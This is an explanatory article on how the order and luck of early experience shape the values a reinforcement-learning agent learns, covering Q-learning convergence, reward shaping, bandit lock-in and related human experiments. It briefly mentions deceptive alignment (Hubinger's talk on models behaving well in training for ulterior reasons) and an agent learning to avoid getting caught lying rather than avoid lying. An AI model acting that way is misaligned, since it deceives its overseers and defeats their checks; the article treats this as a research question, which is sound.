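# Path dependence of learned values on the order of training experience

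## Reward functions, value functions and learned values

In reinforcement learning, a family of machine-learning methods, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that collect reward. A programmer supplies the reward function, a rule that scores what happens to the agent at each step. The agent is not told which actions lead to high scores, so it has to estimate what is worth pursuing from whatever experience it has. Two agents with the same reward function can therefore hold different estimates, at least for a while. Learned values are path-dependent when this difference lasts, and the agents end up preferring different things because their experience came in a different order or began differently. This is of interest in AI safety, where some researchers hope to control the values of future systems by choosing the right reward function.

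The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′, which depends only on s, a and chance. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. In many real tasks the agent sees only part of the state. In Murphy's example, an agent in a maze could see the same view of a door from many places, and the best action may differ between them.

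Take a cleaning robot in a small building. Its reward function gives 1 when the robot reaches its charging dock and 0 at every other step, which is a single line of code. (Reward is not always so simple. When developers train language models on human feedback, a learned model of people's ratings often supplies it.)

Later rewards normally count for less than earlier ones. The programmer sets a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to maximise the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Murphy calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at a distance of 15 steps and 0.84 at 17, so the robot does slightly better by reaching the reward sooner. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. The discount can also represent a chance of 1 − γ that the process ends at the next step, in which case an agent with γ = 0.95 would last about 20 steps on average.

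The value function gives the expected return. It has two common forms. V(s) is the expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent that has Q can choose the available action with the highest Q(s, a). A state can have a high value but yield no reward. The hallway outside the charging room is an example, because the dock is one step further on. Every policy has a true value function, which follows from the environment and the reward function. An agent stores an estimate of it, which researchers also call the value function.

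### How the estimates change

Temporal-difference learning corrects an estimate after each step by comparing it with a slightly better-informed one. In a widespread version, Q-learning, the rule is:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the step size, a small fraction, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state.

Suppose the robot stands at a junction, and its estimates are 0.50 for turning left and 0.51 for turning right. It turns left and reaches the hallway, receiving no reward. Its highest estimate for any action in the hallway is 0.80. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the better-informed figure for turning left is 0 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72. The old estimate was 0.22 below this. The robot closes a tenth of the gap, which raises its estimate for turning left to 0.522, so it will prefer left next time.

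The robot received no reward during that step. Its preference changed only because of another of its estimates, the 0.80 for the hallway, and if that estimate was wrong, the error has spread to the junction. The estimate for turning right stayed at 0.51 because the robot did not go right.

An agent that always takes the action it rates highest, such as turning right, learns nothing further about the others, such as turning left. Designers therefore build in exploration, for instance by making the agent act at random on one step in twenty. Exploration usually reduces immediate reward but may reveal a better action. The agent's choices thus determine which data it learns from, whereas an image classifier's data is fixed in advance when an engineer trains it on a set collection of pictures.

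A table with one entry for each state and action is enough for a small building. Backgammon has around 10²⁰ positions, and for problems of that size the agent uses a neural network, which takes a description of the state and outputs an estimate. Each update adjusts the network's weights, which all states share, so an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. There are far fewer weights than states, so the network cannot be accurate for every state, and it tends to be most accurate for those the agent has visited most. The weights start as random numbers that depend on the run's random seed. Murphy also distinguishes generalising across the states of one environment from generalising across environments, as an agent must do in a video game that generates a new level for every attempt.

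Many agents store past steps in a replay buffer, recording the state, action, reward and next state for each. They train on samples from the buffer and may use the same step many times. This makes the order in which an agent learns from events less dependent on the order in which they happened. It also allows the agent to train repeatedly on its first few experiences, which can produce a primacy bias, a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning.

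Some agents learn a policy and a value function as separate structures. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes actor-critic methods as estimating both at the same time, with the policy called the actor and the value function called the critic. The actor chooses an action, and the critic's estimates help show whether the result was better or worse than expected. If it was better, the actor becomes more likely to choose that action again. For a time, the critic can assign a low value to an action that the actor still chooses.

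A model-based agent also learns a world model, which predicts the results of its actions. It can simulate several plans before it moves and use the value function to score the outcome of each. New information can then change what the agent does without changing how it rates any outcome. If the robot discovers that the hallway door is locked, it will turn right at the junction, but its value estimate for being at the dock will stay the same.

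### What "values" can mean

The word covers at least three things in this field, and they do not always agree.

"Learned values" can mean the critic's value estimates, which are easy to read out but hard to interpret as preferences. Adding 5 to both of the robot's estimates at the junction leaves its choice unchanged, but adding 0.022 to only one of them changes the choice. A low estimate is also ambiguous, because the state may be a poor one or the agent may act badly when it gets there.

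The term "learned values" can mean the choices an agent makes in test situations. If the dock always stood under a green lamp during training, a robot that heads for docks and a robot that heads for green lamps would collect the same reward. To tell them apart, someone has to put the lamp and the dock at opposite ends of a room.

"Learned values" can also mean the desires that people ascribe to an agent that plans. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) gives the example of his own desire to visit Paris, where he has never been. The desire is real and may one day lead him to go, but an observer could not detect it from his travels so far. Byrnes concedes that the line between behaviour and desire is fuzzy and disputed for language models trained on human feedback, but he thinks it is perfectly clear for an agent that uses a separate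 value function to judge plans.

Experiments mostly measure behaviour. The standard record of a training run is the agent's score, which alone is weak evidence about values. The dock-seeker and the lamp-seeker score the same, while two dock-seekers may score differently because one steers badly. Researchers who want to know about goals therefore add tests like the one with the lamp, and some also inspect the critic. Desires in Byrnes's sense are the hardest to study. The agents he mainly has in mind do not exist yet, so evidence about them has to come by analogy from simpler agents, animals or people.

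### Byrnes's picture of brain-like AGI

Those agents are what Byrnes calls brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn as he believes the brain does, by actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning. He divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, learns almost all its content during life. The steering subsystem, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, it determines what the learning subsystem "is being asked to learn". Pain is bad and eating when hungry is good because the steering subsystem scores them that way.

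This neuroscience is contested. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes lists many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, as likely to reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. The argument about AI can still hold if some of the neuroscience is wrong, because it requires only that somebody builds an agent along these lines. Such an agent's source code would have what Byrnes calls a reward function slot, where its programmers could put whatever they liked.

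Everything else about its motivation would come from learning, and Byrnes describes two learning algorithms. One updates the world model. If someone tells him that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, he learns a fact, but his desires don't change. The other updates desires, by temporal-difference learning or something like it. If he tries an activity and finds it very pleasant, he will want to do it again, and if something he used to enjoy becomes unpleasant, he will stop wanting it.

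In an earlier post in the series, *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning*, he gives the example of being downstairs, feeling cold, and thinking of putting on a cosy sweater. The reward will come only when the sweater is on. Past experience of warm sweaters has trained his brain to attach a positive guess to the idea of getting the sweater, and that guess keeps him walking during the thirty seconds on the stairs. The value function in this model therefore rates thoughts and plans, whereas the robot's table rated turns at a junction.

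Textbooks define the value function as a prediction of the sum of all future rewards, but Byrnes suspects that the brain's version predicts something closer to the next reward, whenever that comes. He observes that a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds does not seem twice as bad as one that hurts for 20. The two definitions give the same numbers in a game such as Go, which has a single reward at the end, and he does not think the choice between them matters much for the larger picture.

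In his post *The alignment problem* (2022), Byrnes notes that the value function of a brain-like AGI starts out random and becomes good only through learning. Together, the two algorithms tend to make the agent's desires "an ever-closer match to the reward function". Byrnes considers this useful but also dangerous, because a reward function that people write will have loopholes. He calls it over-sculpting when the match becomes too close and under-sculpting when the updates stop too soon.

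Still, the tendency raises the hope that people could predict what an agent will learn to value by reading its reward function, which may be short and readable, whereas a trained value function is a large mass of numbers that nobody can easily interpret. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes illustrates the reward function's influence with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing itself. If such an agent gets +1 for winning at Reversi and −1 for losing, it becomes superhuman at Reversi with training. If the two signs are swapped, it becomes superhuman at losing, which is in effect another game. Anyone who read the reward code before training could predict which of the two the agent would learn.

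If the same held for a general intelligence, people could learn what it would come to want by reading a few pages of code before it wanted anything. Byrnes sees this as a consolation if learning runs all the way to reward maximisation. People could at least ask which strategies the reward function would rate highly, even if they couldn't predict the agent's exact methods, just as they can't predict a strong chess program's next move. He does not suggest that anyone yet knows the right code to write.

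In the revised series he goes further and plays down the agent's early environment. Programmers can choose a "childhood environment" for their AGI, but it will eventually act in the real world and keep learning there. He compares it to a child who grows up, moves to a distant city and drops the habits that suited the parents' house. He advises people who want the AGI to stay aligned after a long time in the world to focus, as a first approximation, on the reward function and the real world, and to mostly forget about the childhood environment.

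That advice assumes that later experience corrects whatever early experience got wrong. This may be wrong because, as *The alignment problem* explains, many different value functions fit any given history of rewards but disagree about situations the agent has not met. For example, a penalty for lying applies only when somebody notices the lie, so the same record of penalties fits both an aversion to lying and an aversion to getting caught. The reward code does not determine which of them an agent acquires.

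Suppose two copies of the cleaning robot have the same code and the same reward function, but on the first morning one happens to turn left at the junction and the other happens to turn right. From then on they collect different data, correct different estimates and make different choices about where to go next. What else differs between them, and does it still differ after a year?

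## What path dependence means, and when learning is free of it

The two robots have different estimates after their first morning, but their values are path-dependent only if the final result of learning still depends on that morning. If the robots disagree for a week and then reach the same estimates, the first morning affected their earlier estimates but not the final result.

*Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) gives formal definitions for the social sciences that carry over to learning agents. A process is outcome-dependent if what happens in one period depends on the past. It is equilibrium-dependent if the long-run distribution of outcomes also depends on the past. Page illustrates the difference with an urn that starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball. In the Polya process, someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of maroon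 balls eventually settles, perhaps at 80% in one run and 63% in another. In the balancing process, the person adds a ball of the opposite colour instead. Each draw still depends on earlier draws, but the share always approaches one half.

A learning agent can resemble either urn. A robot that happens to do well on the left may turn left more often and neglect the right, as in the Polya process. A robot that overrates the left will go there, collect less reward than it predicted and lower its estimate, as in a balancing process.

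Page also distinguishes the order of events from the events themselves. After three maroon draws and one brown draw from the Polya urn, the chance that the next ball is maroon is the same whatever order the draws came in. Page calls such a process "phat-dependent", an anagram of "path", and reserves "path-dependent" for processes in which the order can matter. Writers on machine learning rarely make this distinction. They use "path-dependent" for effects of order, of different early experience and often of different starting weights, so separating these effects takes careful experiments.

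### Four cases and how to tell them apart

In the narrowest case of path dependence, two agents learn from the same data in different orders. To test this case, a researcher can record everything one agent experiences, create two untrained agents with identical weights, and train each on the record in a different order. Neither agent chooses its own actions, so only the order can make them differ.

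The order of just two experiences can affect what the robot learns. Suppose it goes from the junction to the hallway and then to the dock, where it receives a reward of 1. All its estimates start at 0, with γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.5. If it learns from the moves in the order they happened, the junction estimate stays at 0 because the hallway estimate is still 0, and the hallway estimate then rises to 0.5. In reverse order, the hallway estimate rises to 0.5 first, and the junction estimate then rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The difference disappears if the robot learns from both moves many times, because in either order the estimates approach 1 for the hallway and 0.9 for the junction.

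Early learning can also change which data the agent collects later. To isolate this effect, researchers can compare agents that gather their own data with agents that all train on one shared record. If values differ within the first group but not the second, data collection is responsible. *Learning to Choose* (2026) proposes a more direct test for a system that picks among statistical methods. The test forces a different first choice in each set of runs, then computes a path-dependence score from how much the best rewards vary between the sets. Because the score compares rewards, it would not distinguish two agents that earn the same reward while pursuing different things, like the dock-seeker and the lamp-seeker.

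Agents trained on the same data can learn different values. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents on 57 Atari video games. In each pair, an active agent played the game, and a passive agent learned from the active agent's data. Both received the same batches in the same order, but their networks had different starting weights. After 100 million steps of training, their preferred actions differed in more than 75% of states on average, and the passive agents generally played badly. The two networks tended to agree about the actions that the active agent usually took, but less so about the others, for which there was little data.

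The 75% figure probably overstates how far their values diverged, since a tiny difference between two estimates can reverse a choice. But the performance gap was real, and starting weights did not fully explain it. In another version, Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent, froze it, and let an exact copy continue learning from the frozen agent's play. The copy's performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. An agent can discover that an estimate is mistaken by acting on it, which the copy could not do. Agents that collect their own data can therefore lose early differences as well as develop them.

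A third source of variation is the random seed, which usually fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. A researcher can separate the two by giving each its own seed and running every combination. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) used this design and found that some seeds of each kind did better than others. Results varied most on small datasets, where some runs scored no better than always guessing the most common answer.

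Runs can be much more alike when there is more data. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 language model training runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Training generally went the same way across seeds, apart from a few outlier runs. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examined variants of these runs in which only the starting weights or only the data order changed. The kinds of text that contributed most to learning at each stage were similar across the variants, although data order seemed to matter somewhat more than starting weights. These models learn to predict text from a fixed collection, whereas in reinforcement learning a different seed can also change the agent's early actions and therefore the data it learns from.

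The timing of a disturbance matters too. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues made extremely small changes to otherwise identical training runs. Changes during an initial "chaotic" phase reliably made the runs diverge, but the effect weakened rapidly as training went on. Researchers can repeat such a test at several points in training to find when a run's course becomes hard to alter.

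Finally, two agents may differ only because their training has not finished. Training them for longer tests this by showing whether the gap closes. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, using image classifiers whose random starting weights ranged from small to large. They trained the networks at a low step size with stochastic gradient descent, the basic method of adjusting weights in small steps. Every group fitted at least 99.5% of its training images, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Extending training from 300 passes through the data to 5,000 barely changed the spread, so unfinished training did not explain it.

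Other training methods removed most or all of the difference. With Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight, the spread fell from 26.5 percentage points to 4.3. With well-tuned gradient descent, which used larger steps and a constant pull of the weights towards zero, it fell to 0. Das and colleagues argue that the number of passes is a poor measure of how much a network has had time to forget. For the pull towards zero, they instead measure this by multiplying the pull's strength by the sum of the step sizes so far. A long run with tiny steps may therefore preserve an early difference that a shorter run with larger steps would erase.

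No finite experiment can prove that a gap will last forever. Page points out that a process with very many states may take so long to reach equilibrium that the equilibrium is useless as a prediction. If two robots would need a thousand years to agree, their owner can treat the gap between them as permanent.

### High and low path dependence

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes two ways the training of large neural networks might work in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk on whether AI systems might behave well in training for ulterior reasons. Under high path dependence, different training runs can produce very different models, and predicting the result requires following the steps by which each one developed. Under low path dependence, similar training processes reach essentially the same simple solution whatever happens early on.

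Hubinger finds evidence both for and against path dependence. Copies of a language model trained further on the same data sometimes generalised in completely different ways, and reinforcement learning runs with an identical set-up can succeed or learn almost nothing. The evidence against includes grokking, in which a network seems to learn nothing useful about an arithmetic task for a long time and then finds the exact algorithm. Hubinger also cites a finding by Mingard and others that gradient descent reaches a given solution about as often as that solution appears among randomly drawn networks that perform well.

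He leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both possible. The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker evidence about values than it looks, because a run that learns nothing has not acquired a different goal. The language-model result is more relevant, since those models did equally well on the task and differed only in new situations.

The 2022 post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* breaks the contrast into eight strands. It defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training, which includes small differences in how two laboratories implement the same method. Four of the strands bear most directly on learned values:

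- Variance across runs is how much the final models differ when only the random seed changes. The post's authors are interested in internal workings and goals as well as behaviour.
- Stable clusters exist if the models fall into a few distinct types and stay there. A small nudge to a model's weights would then fade with further training, but a large one could move it to another type for good.
- Mid-training checks have predictive power if a researcher can pause a run and tell how it will end. The post's example is a reinforcement learning agent that acquires the wrong goal half the time.
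- Circuits are parts of a network that do a particular job, and those that form early may survive or give way to better ones. The authors are especially interested in whether some general-purpose circuitry develops late and replaces much of what came before.

They suspect that the strands go together but offer no proof. They also suggest a simpler approach based on two measures. Consistency over time is how well a model's properties in the middle of training predict its final properties, and consistency between runs is how well one run predicts the result of another with slightly different settings. High path dependence is supposed to mean more consistency over time and less between runs, but they leave open whether the two really trade off. Hubinger allows that a training process could have both, in which case its early stages would predict its later ones and every run would go the same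 way.

If the properties a model acquires early in training persist, developers can check its goals while it is still simple and correct them with some hope that the correction will last. But this persistence also means that two laboratories following nearly the same procedure may get models with different goals.

One commenter objected to classing machine learning as a whole as either high or low in path dependence. The commenter argued that some training processes are probably highly path-dependent and others are not, and that developers can choose between them. Later results from Das and colleagues support this. When they trained the same network on the same images, its starting weights had a large effect under one method and none under another.

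Commenters also disagreed about what counts as path dependence. One trained a small network for about 100 steps with a penalty on large weights, then removed the penalty. The network kept an unusual way of separating its data for at least 5,000 further steps. An opponent accepted that a deliberate intervention could do this but would not call it path dependence, because almost all ordinary runs would still end in the same place. For someone predicting an agent's values from its reward function, ordinary runs indicate how reliable the prediction is by default, while the intervention shows that the reward function alone does not determine the result.

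Another commenter expected most of the path dependence that matters for safety to come from a model's influence on its own training data. That influence is present by default in reinforcement learning.

### When every order leads to the same values

For one simple kind of agent, there is a proof that the path does not matter in the end. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, considered an agent that keeps its estimates in a table. The target is Q*, the table of true values for an agent that acts as well as possible. It satisfies

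Q*(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

for every state and action. Only one table does so. If someone takes any two tables and applies the right-hand side to both, the largest difference between them shrinks to at most γ times what it was. Repeating this brings all tables to the same place.

A Q-learning agent has to approach this table through one experience at a time. Let αᵢ be the step size on the i-th occasion that the agent tries a given action in a given state. The theorem covers a finite environment whose rules do not change, with bounded rewards, and it requires for every state and action that

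α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞  and  α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞.

The agent's estimates then converge to Q* with probability 1, whatever their starting values and the order of the experiences. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) points out that, since no step size exceeds 1, the first sum can be infinite only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. One suitable sequence of step sizes is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

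To prove the theorem, Watkins and Dayan imagine writing each experience on a card and stacking the cards in order, with the starting values at the bottom. To value an action, a player goes down from the top, looking for cards that match the state and action. At each match, the player flips a coin that comes up heads with probability equal to that card's step size. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card and moves to the state it records, continuing with the cards below. On tails, the player keeps searching. The player never puts a card back, so they eventually reach the bottom card and collect the starting value written there. But as the deck grows, the chance of reaching the bottom within any fixed number of moves tends to zero, and discounting shrinks whatever the player collects after many moves, so the starting values stop mattering. The cards higher up, taken together, come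 to reflect the true odds in the environment.

Even then, two agents can behave differently. Watkins and Dayan note that although Q* is unique, there may be more than one best policy. If two routes to the dock are equally short, two robots with identical estimates may take different routes forever.

### What happens when a condition fails

The smallest example of an order effect has one action, which ends the episode and gives a reward of 1 on one occasion and 0 on another. The estimate of the action's value starts at 0, and the step size is always 0.5.

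| Order of rewards | After the first | After the second | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0, then 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The most recent reward has a weight of 0.5, the earlier one 0.25 and the starting value 0.25. The agent therefore favours recent data. This is the opposite of a primacy bias, but both are forms of path dependence. An agent that takes a plain average gives the two rewards equal weight, so its estimate is 0.5 in either order.

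A constant step size breaks the condition on the squares. With the robot's earlier step size of 0.1, the starting value's weight falls below 1% after 44 visits, but the latest reward always has a weight of 10%. If rewards vary by chance, the estimate keeps changing, and its value at any time depends on recent experience. This is outcome dependence in Page's sense, because the early history still fades. Breaking the condition does not always lead to path dependence, because the estimates converge even with a constant step size if every action always has the same result.

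Step sizes that shrink too fast have a more lasting effect, because their sum is finite. Regehr and Ayoub's formulas give the starting value a weight of (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αₙ) after n visits. With step sizes of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, this product falls towards one half. Two agents that start at 0 and 1 and then receive the same rewards from the action in the table always stay at least 0.5 apart.

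The theorem also assumes that the environment stays the same. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study learners that move between an environment that rewards only finishing a task and one that sometimes rewards following a rule of conduct instead. Their basic learner counts how often each action earned a reward. If it begins with no preference and each action earns 100 rewards, it then chooses the actions equally often, whatever order the rewards came in. They also tested small neural networks. After 20,000 rounds in the mixed environment, a network that trained on its whole history had come close to the true reward frequencies. A network that trained only on its newest observation was still far from them and no longer improving, because each update pulled it towards the latest result. The reward rule changes when these learners change environments, so this is not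 path dependence in the strict sense, but it illustrates how an agent's memory determines whether order matters.

Watkins and Dayan observe that replaying old experiences biases an agent towards the sample it happened to collect. If the agent replayed them without end, it would learn the best actions for that sample, which may not be the best for the real environment. The order of the experiences would then not matter, but agents with different samples might still learn different actions.

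The theorem also requires the agent to store its estimates in a table. Watkins had already found that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly when the estimates are stored in another form. In a neural network, correcting one estimate can make another less accurate, and there may be several value functions to which learning could converge.

### Starting values as a hidden reward

Under the theorem's conditions, an agent's starting values eventually stop mattering. A 2003 result by Eric Wiewiora is about their effect before then. It concerns shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide an agent towards its goal. In potential-based shaping, the programmer assigns a number Φ(s) to each state, and the agent receives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on top of its normal reward whenever it moves from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell had already shown that this bonus leaves the best policies unchanged.

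*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) compares an agent that receives the bonus with one that gets no bonus but starts with estimates higher by Φ(s) in each state. Suppose Φ is 0.2 at the junction and 0.8 in the hallway, and the shaped agent starts with estimates of 0. When it moves from the junction to the hallway without a normal reward, its bonus is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.52. With a step size of 0.1, its estimate for the junction rises by 0.052. The other agent starts at 0.2 for the junction and 0.8 for the hallway. Its error is also 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.52, so its estimate for the junction rises by the same 0.052, to 0.252.

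The same cancellation occurs at every later step, as long as the two agents have the same experiences. In any state s, their estimates always differ by Φ(s) for every action. Most common policies depend only on the differences between the actions' estimated values, so both agents choose each action with the same probability. Starting values can therefore guide an agent as an extra reward would, even though they are not part of its reward code.

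The equivalence has limits. Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it cannot describe a robot that starts out preferring left to right at the junction. Wiewiora proved the equivalence only for values stored in tables and left neural networks as an open problem. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) describes the necessary conditions as unrealistically strict.

Starting values can also greatly affect how long learning takes. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that an agent that has to find a goal may need time exponential in the number of states and actions if its estimates start too low. With optimistic estimates in a deterministic environment, the time grows far more slowly. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, on a 25-by-25 grid, the benefit of shaping depended on the starting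 estimates even though Φ was the true value of each state. With such a Φ, the best actions have a shaped value of 0 and the others have lower values, so an agent whose estimates start just below 0 will rank a best action first soon after trying it.

All of this depends on the agent trying the action. Watkins and Dayan concede that requiring infinitely many visits may seem strong, but they maintain that no method could guarantee the best policy under a weaker condition when outcomes involve chance. If the robot stops turning left, its estimate for turning left stops changing, and no choice of step size can correct it. In a small building, moving at random on one step in twenty would keep the robot trying both turns. An agent that explores less, or cannot return to a state, may permanently reject an option after a few bad results.

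## When early outcomes decide what the agent tries again

The bandit problem, named after slot machines, is the simplest setting for studying how an agent comes to reject a good option permanently. At each step, the agent chooses one of a few options and sees only that option's payoff.

### Two options and a bad first result

Suppose option A always gives a reward of 0.5, while option B gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. B is the better choice because its average reward is 0.6. The agent already knows A's reward and estimates B's by averaging the results so far. It tries B once and then acts greedily, choosing B as long as its estimate is at least 0.5 and switching to A otherwise.

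The first result from B is 0 with probability 0.4. The agent's estimate of B is then 0, so it switches to A. A always returns 0.5, which matches the agent's estimate, so the agent never switches back. As a result, 40% of agents abandon the better option after a single try.

The others may still leave later. B's average is at least 0.5 as long as the agent has had no more losses than wins, so it leaves as soon as losses are one ahead. Let x be the probability that this ever happens, starting from a level score. Either the next result is a loss, or it is a win and the losses then have to gain two places, one after the other. Therefore

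x = 0.4 + 0.6x²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. The smaller one is correct, because wins are more common and tend to pull ahead. It is also what the gambler's-ruin formula gives, as 0.4/0.6. Two thirds of the agents leave B for ever, most of them early:

| Tries of B | Agents that have left B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% |
| 3 | 49.6% |
| 5 | 54.2% |
| 7 | 57.0% |
| no limit | 66.7% |

The order of the results matters here as well as their number. Suppose B's first four payoffs are fixed in advance as three wins and one loss. If the loss comes last, the agent has an estimate of 0.75 and stays with B. If the loss comes first, the agent leaves with an estimate of 0 and never sees the three wins.

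An agent that makes the opposite error, overrating B, eventually corrects it. If B paid 1 with probability only 0.4, an agent with a lucky start would overrate it, but would keep choosing it and accumulate losses. The same reasoning gives x = 1, so every agent would eventually leave B, after five tries on average. A greedy agent can therefore stay wrong about B forever only if it underrates it.

### How exploration removes the effect

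If the agent now chooses at random on one step in twenty, half of these choices fall on B, so an agent that has switched to A still tries B about once in 40 steps. An agent leaves B when its losses there exceed its wins by one, and it then needs five more tries on average for the wins to equal the losses. It therefore returns to B after about 200 steps on average. Agents leave twice on average, so they spend about 400 steps away in total. In the long run, every agent's average for B approaches 0.6 and every agent prefers B. Once an agent has settled on B, it loses only 0.1 on one step in 40 by choosing at random.

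Designers often reduce exploration as training goes on, and the rate of reduction determines whether the agent is sure to try B again. If the chance of a random choice at step t is 1/t, the agent will still try B infinitely often. If it is 1/t², the expected number of random choices in all of training is less than two, and some agents will never try B again.

Random choices also work poorly when an option is hard to reach. Suppose the agent can reach it only by making ten moves in a row that it currently rates as the worse of two. If it has one chance in 40 of making each move, it will make all ten about once in 10¹⁶ attempts. An agent can therefore keep exploring forever, as the theorem requires, and still be locked in in practice.

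### When giving up is rational

The greedy agent ignores the value of finding out more about B, but even an optimal learner, which takes that value into account, can end up with the worse option. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) studied a seller who can charge one of a few prices, does not know how customers will respond, and discounts future profit. He showed that a seller who follows the optimal strategy may still settle permanently on the wrong price.

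The biology paper *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* (Meacham and Bergstrom, 2016) illustrates the reason with a fable about a fox that comes across one burrow after another. If the fox digs, it finds either a rabbit, worth 1, or a badger, worth −1. Walking past is worth 0. In a good environment a quarter of burrows hold badgers, and in a bad one three quarters do. The fox starts out thinking the two environments are equally likely. It has a 5% chance of dying at each step, so its discount factor is 0.95.

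Each badger triples the odds that the environment is bad, and each rabbit divides them by three. After one badger the probability of a bad environment is 0.75, and the next burrow has an expected payoff of −0.25. The fox should dig anyway, because it can go on eating rabbits for the rest of its life if the environment turns out to be good. Once it has found two more badgers than rabbits, the probability of a bad environment is 0.9 and the fox should stop.

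The difference comes from the value of a further trial. Suppose the fox dug until badgers had gained one more place and then gave up. On average, it would receive about 7.0 in a good environment, where two thirds of such foxes would never have to stop, and lose about 0.9 in a bad one. When the probability of a bad environment is 0.75, the trial is worth 0.25 × 7.0 − 0.75 × 0.9, or about 1.1. When that probability is 0.9, the trial is worth about −0.1.

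In a good environment, the chance that badgers ever get two ahead is (1/3)², or one in nine. Meacham and Bergstrom found that after 20 burrows, 11.1% of foxes in good environments wrongly believed that their environment was probably bad. Only 0.2% of foxes in bad environments made the opposite mistake. With a more optimistic rule, some of the unlucky foxes would keep trying, but foxes would earn less on average, because nine in ten of those that give up are right to do so.

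How often the error occurs depends on how much the learner cares about the future. If the fox had only a 1% chance of dying at each step, its best policy would be to continue until badgers were four ahead, and the share of foxes that wrongly gave up would fall to 1 in 81. That share would not reach zero at any fixed discount. So two optimal learners with the same reward function and the same initial beliefs can behave differently for the rest of their lives because of luck in their first few trials.

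### The hot stove effect

Researchers who study organisations and human judgement call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. The name, as Fujikawa recalls in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, comes from a cat that once jumped on a hot stove and now will not jump even on a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, introduced the effect in a mathematical model to explain why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and change. They showed that a learner can behave this way without any such dislike. If it simply repeats what has worked, it will become biased against risky and unfamiliar options, because those are the most likely to look worse at first than they are.

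In this model, slower or less precise learning weakens the bias but also makes the agent slower to leave a worse option. In the two-option example, if the agent gives B ten tries before judging it, its chance of leaving permanently falls from 67% to 41%. But if B were the worse option, with a win probability of 0.4, the same rule would keep the agent there for at least ten tries instead of an average of five.

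Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends the result to learners that sample an option less when they think it is inferior, rather than avoiding it completely. Suppose an agent tries B nine more times after a first win but only once more after a first loss. Its expected final average is 0.64 in the first case and 0.30 in the second. The average across all agents is 0.504, below B's true value of 0.6, because later samples dilute a good first impression more than a bad one.

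### Experiments with people

*Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004) tested whether people show this asymmetry, using a computer game called *BeanFest* in which players learn which beans to eat. The beans differed in shape and number of speckles. Some gave the player 10 units of energy and others took 10 away, but players found out which only if they ate the bean. In the first experiment, 88 students saw 36 beans three times each and then classified them as good or bad without feedback. They got 77% of the bad beans right but only 61% of the good ones.

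The second experiment, with 208 students, tested whether the asymmetry arose because people pay more attention to bad outcomes. Half of the players also learned what each rejected bean would have done. They remembered good and bad beans equally well, whereas the other half again remembered the bad ones better. This is strong evidence that the asymmetry came from missing information. Two further experiments encouraged some players to take more risks, in one case by making good beans add 10 points and bad ones subtract only 2. These players tried more beans, and their asymmetry was smaller but did not disappear.

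The fifth experiment is the closest to a test of lock-in. Fazio and colleagues gave 75 students advice, supposedly from successful earlier players, about round beans with few speckles. Some of the advice was false. Players who had wrongly heard that the beans were good tried them, lost energy, and by the fourth encounter avoided them as often as players who had been correctly warned. Players who had wrongly heard that the beans were bad mostly avoided them, and the rate at which they tried them hardly changed over 15 encounters. A minority tried the beans anyway and could learn that they were good.

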